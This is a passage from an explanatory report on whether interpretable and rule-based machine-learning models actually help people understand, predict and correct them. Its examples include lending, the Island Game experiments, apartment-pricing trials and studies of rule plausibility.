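But the weights are often spread over too many cases for anyone to inspect. Miftachov and colleagues measure this spread by the number of equally weighted cases that would match it. For the best version, that number averaged about 29 percent of the training cases, so a lender with 10,000 past borrowers might have 2,900 records to look through. A version that uses only the five nearest cases solves this problem, but its average accuracy was 81.28 percent, a loss of 1.6 points.

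The 512 numbers also remain opaque, so the lender can see that two borrowers count as similar but not why. The researchers examined this on a diabetes dataset by comparing KernelICL's five nearest patients with the five nearest by ordinary distance. KernelICL's neighbours were closer to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors, and further away in insulin and skin thickness. KernelICL classified 75.3 percent of the 154 test patients correctly, compared with 68.8 percent for ordinary nearest neighbours. These results suggest that the network's measure of similarity made medical sense on average, but a doctor still can't tell why it matched one particular patient with another.

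An applicant told "You resemble five people who defaulted" would have even less information to act on, because this doesn't tell them what to correct or contest. The lender also can't simply hand over five other people's financial records. Under the Court's ruling, if the explanation depended on those records, the lender would have to give them to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the applicant's right to an explanation against the borrowers' privacy.

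## What people understand from readable models

Studies that compare readable models with black boxes mostly measure readability by counting rules, leaves or components. Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, proposed testing people instead. In 1988 he set out three criteria for learning programs, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarize as follows:

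- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches a person what it has learned, and that person then does better than someone who studied only the training data.

Only the ultra-strong criterion depends on a reader. A neural network can meet the weak criterion, and a rule learner can meet the strong one even if it produces 1,483 rules that nobody reads.

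Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, express the third criterion as a number:

explanatory effect = average score of people who saw the learned rules − average score of people who saw only the examples

If loan officers who have read a learned rule list judge 80 percent of new applications correctly, and officers who have only studied past cases judge 70 percent correctly, the effect of reading the rules is 10 percentage points. The effect is negative if the officers who read the rules do worse.

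### Rules that people couldn't find for themselves

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a problem in made-up chemistry so that participants wouldn't recognize it. Participants couldn't work out the relation from the examples, but they could apply the definition that a program had learned from the same examples. The definition is very short, though, so the result doesn't show that people would learn as much from a typical rule list.

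In a separate experiment, the team tested what makes such definitions hard to follow. They gave 78 cognitive science students rules for four unnamed family relations, then asked them to answer seven questions about each relation and to name it. Some students saw the words "mother" and "father" in the rules, and others saw meaningless codes. For two of the relations, each student got a version with an extra part that stood for "parent", which shortens the longer definitions.

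| Relation | Rules without the extra part | Rules with it | Average score, named correctly | Average score, named wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The number of rules was a poor guide to difficulty. All students together averaged 6.2 out of 7 on "great-grandparent" but 4.2 on "ancestor", which never needs more than four rules. The definition of "ancestor" refers to itself (a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor), so the reader has to apply it repeatedly. Everyone did "ancestor" last, so tiredness may also have lowered the scores.

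Shortening the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three seemed to help only when students saw meaningless codes and named the relation after answering. The gain was about 1.6 questions and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Students who gave a relation the right name answered between 1 and 2.7 more questions correctly. The name may have helped them, or they may have found the name because they already understood the rules. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some wrote down names for the coded parts before answering, without being asked. So if a model's parts have no names, at least some readers will invent them and may get them wrong.

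### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues found both a benefit and a harm in the same experiment. They used the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in disguise. Two players take turns claiming nine territories, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A "pair" is two of the three territories needed, with the third still free. A program learned rules for three kinds of position:

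1. **Win in one move:** complete an island or a set of three.
2. **Win in two:** make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, since your opponent can block only one.
3. **Win in three:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person chose moves in 15 positions, practised on examples, and then chose moves in 15 more. Everyone saw the correct answers during practice, and one group also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the learned rules. The analysis covered the 58 people, 29 in each group, whose first scores were in the middle of the range.

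For wins in two moves, the people with explanations did better afterwards than those without (p = 0.028). For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in three moves, they made people worse (p = 0.005). Only the harm would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of position.

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A learned rule does harm if it is too complex for people to take in, because they learn part of it and apply that part wrongly. It brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly, as with wins in one move. The idea comes from Michie. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), he described a "human window" of programs that require neither too much memory nor too much calculation from a person.

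The participants' written answers fit this account. When asked to describe their strategy, people rarely described more than two to four of the seven parts of the full three-move rule. None of the 86 written answers about wins in three moves described the whole strategy correctly. But the researchers estimated the limit from the same experiment that showed the harm, so they still need to show that the limit can predict harm in a new experiment. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already knew how to play.

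In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the explanations. They taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test rules out about half of the possible faults, whatever its result. A program learned rules for this strategy, and language models turned the rules into plain English. Three language models graded the explanations, including two that had helped to write them. On the tasks of two earlier studies, they preferred these automated explanations to the handmade ones.

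The trial had 144 participants. Forty worked without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. All then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those who read the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on the circuits than those who had none, a large effect. The language models' longer explanations still didn't help. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, which had only about 19 people per group, so it needs repeating. But it agrees with the Island Game result that people gain from an explanation only if it is simple enough for the task. Newer language models may write better explanations, but the trial is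 a good reason not to let a language model judge whether people will find an explanation clear.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Michie's test measures whether people get better at a task. A lender may also want its staff to know what the model will predict, to follow it when it is right and to overrule it when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested all three in four experiments with 3,800 people.

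Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while for others the model was a black box. Both models predicted the same price for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

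To test whether people would catch the model's mistakes, the researchers included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it far too high.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Two visible inputs compared with an eight-input black box | Catching the mistake on the three-bathroom apartment |
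|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | easier to predict; people followed it no more closely | worse when the weights were visible |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | the same | worse when the weights were visible |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimate before they saw the model | people followed it no more closely | no difference |
| 4 | 800 | some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | not tested | worse when the weights were visible, but no difference with the warning |

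The clear two-input model was the easiest to predict, which supports the usual case for small models. But people didn't follow it more closely, although on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were. In the third experiment, the researchers measured this as

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ gap between the first estimate and the model's

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and changes their answer to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. People's weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box.

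The results for mistakes go against a common argument for readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights drew people's attention away from the apartment. The difference disappeared when people were warned about the odd number of bathrooms. It also disappeared when they made their own estimates first, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment closely. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices.

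This result is consistent with the story of the asthma rule, because the pneumonia team was inspecting a model for faults, whereas these participants were pricing apartments one at a time. The researchers themselves had chosen the strange apartments by reading the weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. A lender could have analysts inspect the whole model before anyone uses it, and then have loan officers record their own judgment of an application before seeing the model's prediction. But the participants were members of the public using a linear model, and experts with a rule list might behave differently.

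How much people understand also depends on the form of the explanation. In the user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people were better at understanding displays of which inputs mattered and pictures of the boundary between classes than the model's structure or a counterfactual (a statement of what would have changed the result). Seeing the model's full structure first didn't consistently help them understand the other explanations. The result for counterfactuals matters to lenders because the Court of Justice of the European Union has suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy an applicant's right to an explanation.

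### Convincing rules and understood rules

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes a model's comprehensibility from its plausibility. One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. The rule "predict that everyone will repay" is comprehensible, but few lenders would accept it. A doctor may accept the rule "if glucose is normal, predict no diabetes" but misread it, not knowing that a tuning program has widened "normal" to include 130.

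Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They showed paid online workers 158 pairs of rules. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that applied to about the same number of cases. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the longer rule in that pair used four facts about the gills, stalk, ring and spores. The workers chose the rule they found more plausible and marked their preference as strong or weak. In the table, a correlation above zero means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

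| What the rules predicted | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation with length | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |

People preferred longer rules on two of the four subjects and had no clear preference on the other two.

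The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether people had misread the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means two groups of people, but in a rule "and" means that both conditions must hold. A reader who gets this wrong will think that an extra condition makes a rule apply to more cases instead of fewer. After the researchers added questions about rules with contradictory conditions to the entry quiz, the share of workers who failed it rose from 13 to 44 percent for the mushrooms and from 11 to 31 percent for the cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for the cities but remained for the mushrooms.

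Those failure rates are worrying, because they suggest that many people misread even a single short rule. The usual measures of size can't detect this. Breaking a long rule into separate tests, as a decision tree does, might help. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspect that people may prefer trees for this reason, but they didn't test it.

In a third experiment, the workers also saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. They tended to prefer rules with a higher success rate, but the number of films had no measurable effect on their preference. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 percent) and the second for 29 of 55 (53 percent). The second figure could easily be off by 13 points and the first by only three, so the one-point difference is too small to show that the second rule is better. A lender that shows staff only each rule's accuracy would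 encourage this mistake.

Older studies seem to disagree about model size, partly because they measured different things. According to the review by Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had people answer questions using models of different sizes, and people were slower and less accurate with larger models. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) also found that more complex trees were harder to use. But when Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which models they found more understandable, the students chose larger ones for data about employment, a familiar subject, and smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Doctors in a 1993 study by Kononenko rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a model that showed how every input counted for or against the diagnosis.

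Small models seem easier to use, other things being equal, but people don't always find them more convincing. The way the rules fit together matters too. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people wrote descriptions of the classes from either rule sets or rule lists. The descriptions written from rule sets were three times as accurate and took less time to write. That makes sense, because a reader of a rule list has to remember that none of the earlier rules applied.

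User ratings also cast doubt on the idea that accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) asked users about five common algorithms on four datasets, which included high- and low-stakes tasks and predictions of both classes and numbers. They found that the trade-off was much less gradual than the usual straight line and varied with the situation. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) continued the work in a journal article with nearly the same title. Herm's dissertation describes the result as a trade-off with three distinct groups of algorithms. *Research paper published in IJIM*, an announcement from OVGU, one of the team's universities, adds that an algorithm that is interpretable in theory isn't necessarily explainable to its users.

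If users find two algorithms about equally explainable, a lender can choose the more accurate one with little loss of perceived explainability. But these ratings measure how explainable an algorithm seems, which is closer to how plausible users find it than to how well they understand it. To test whether its staff understand a model, the lender would have to give them new applications and ask what the model will predict.
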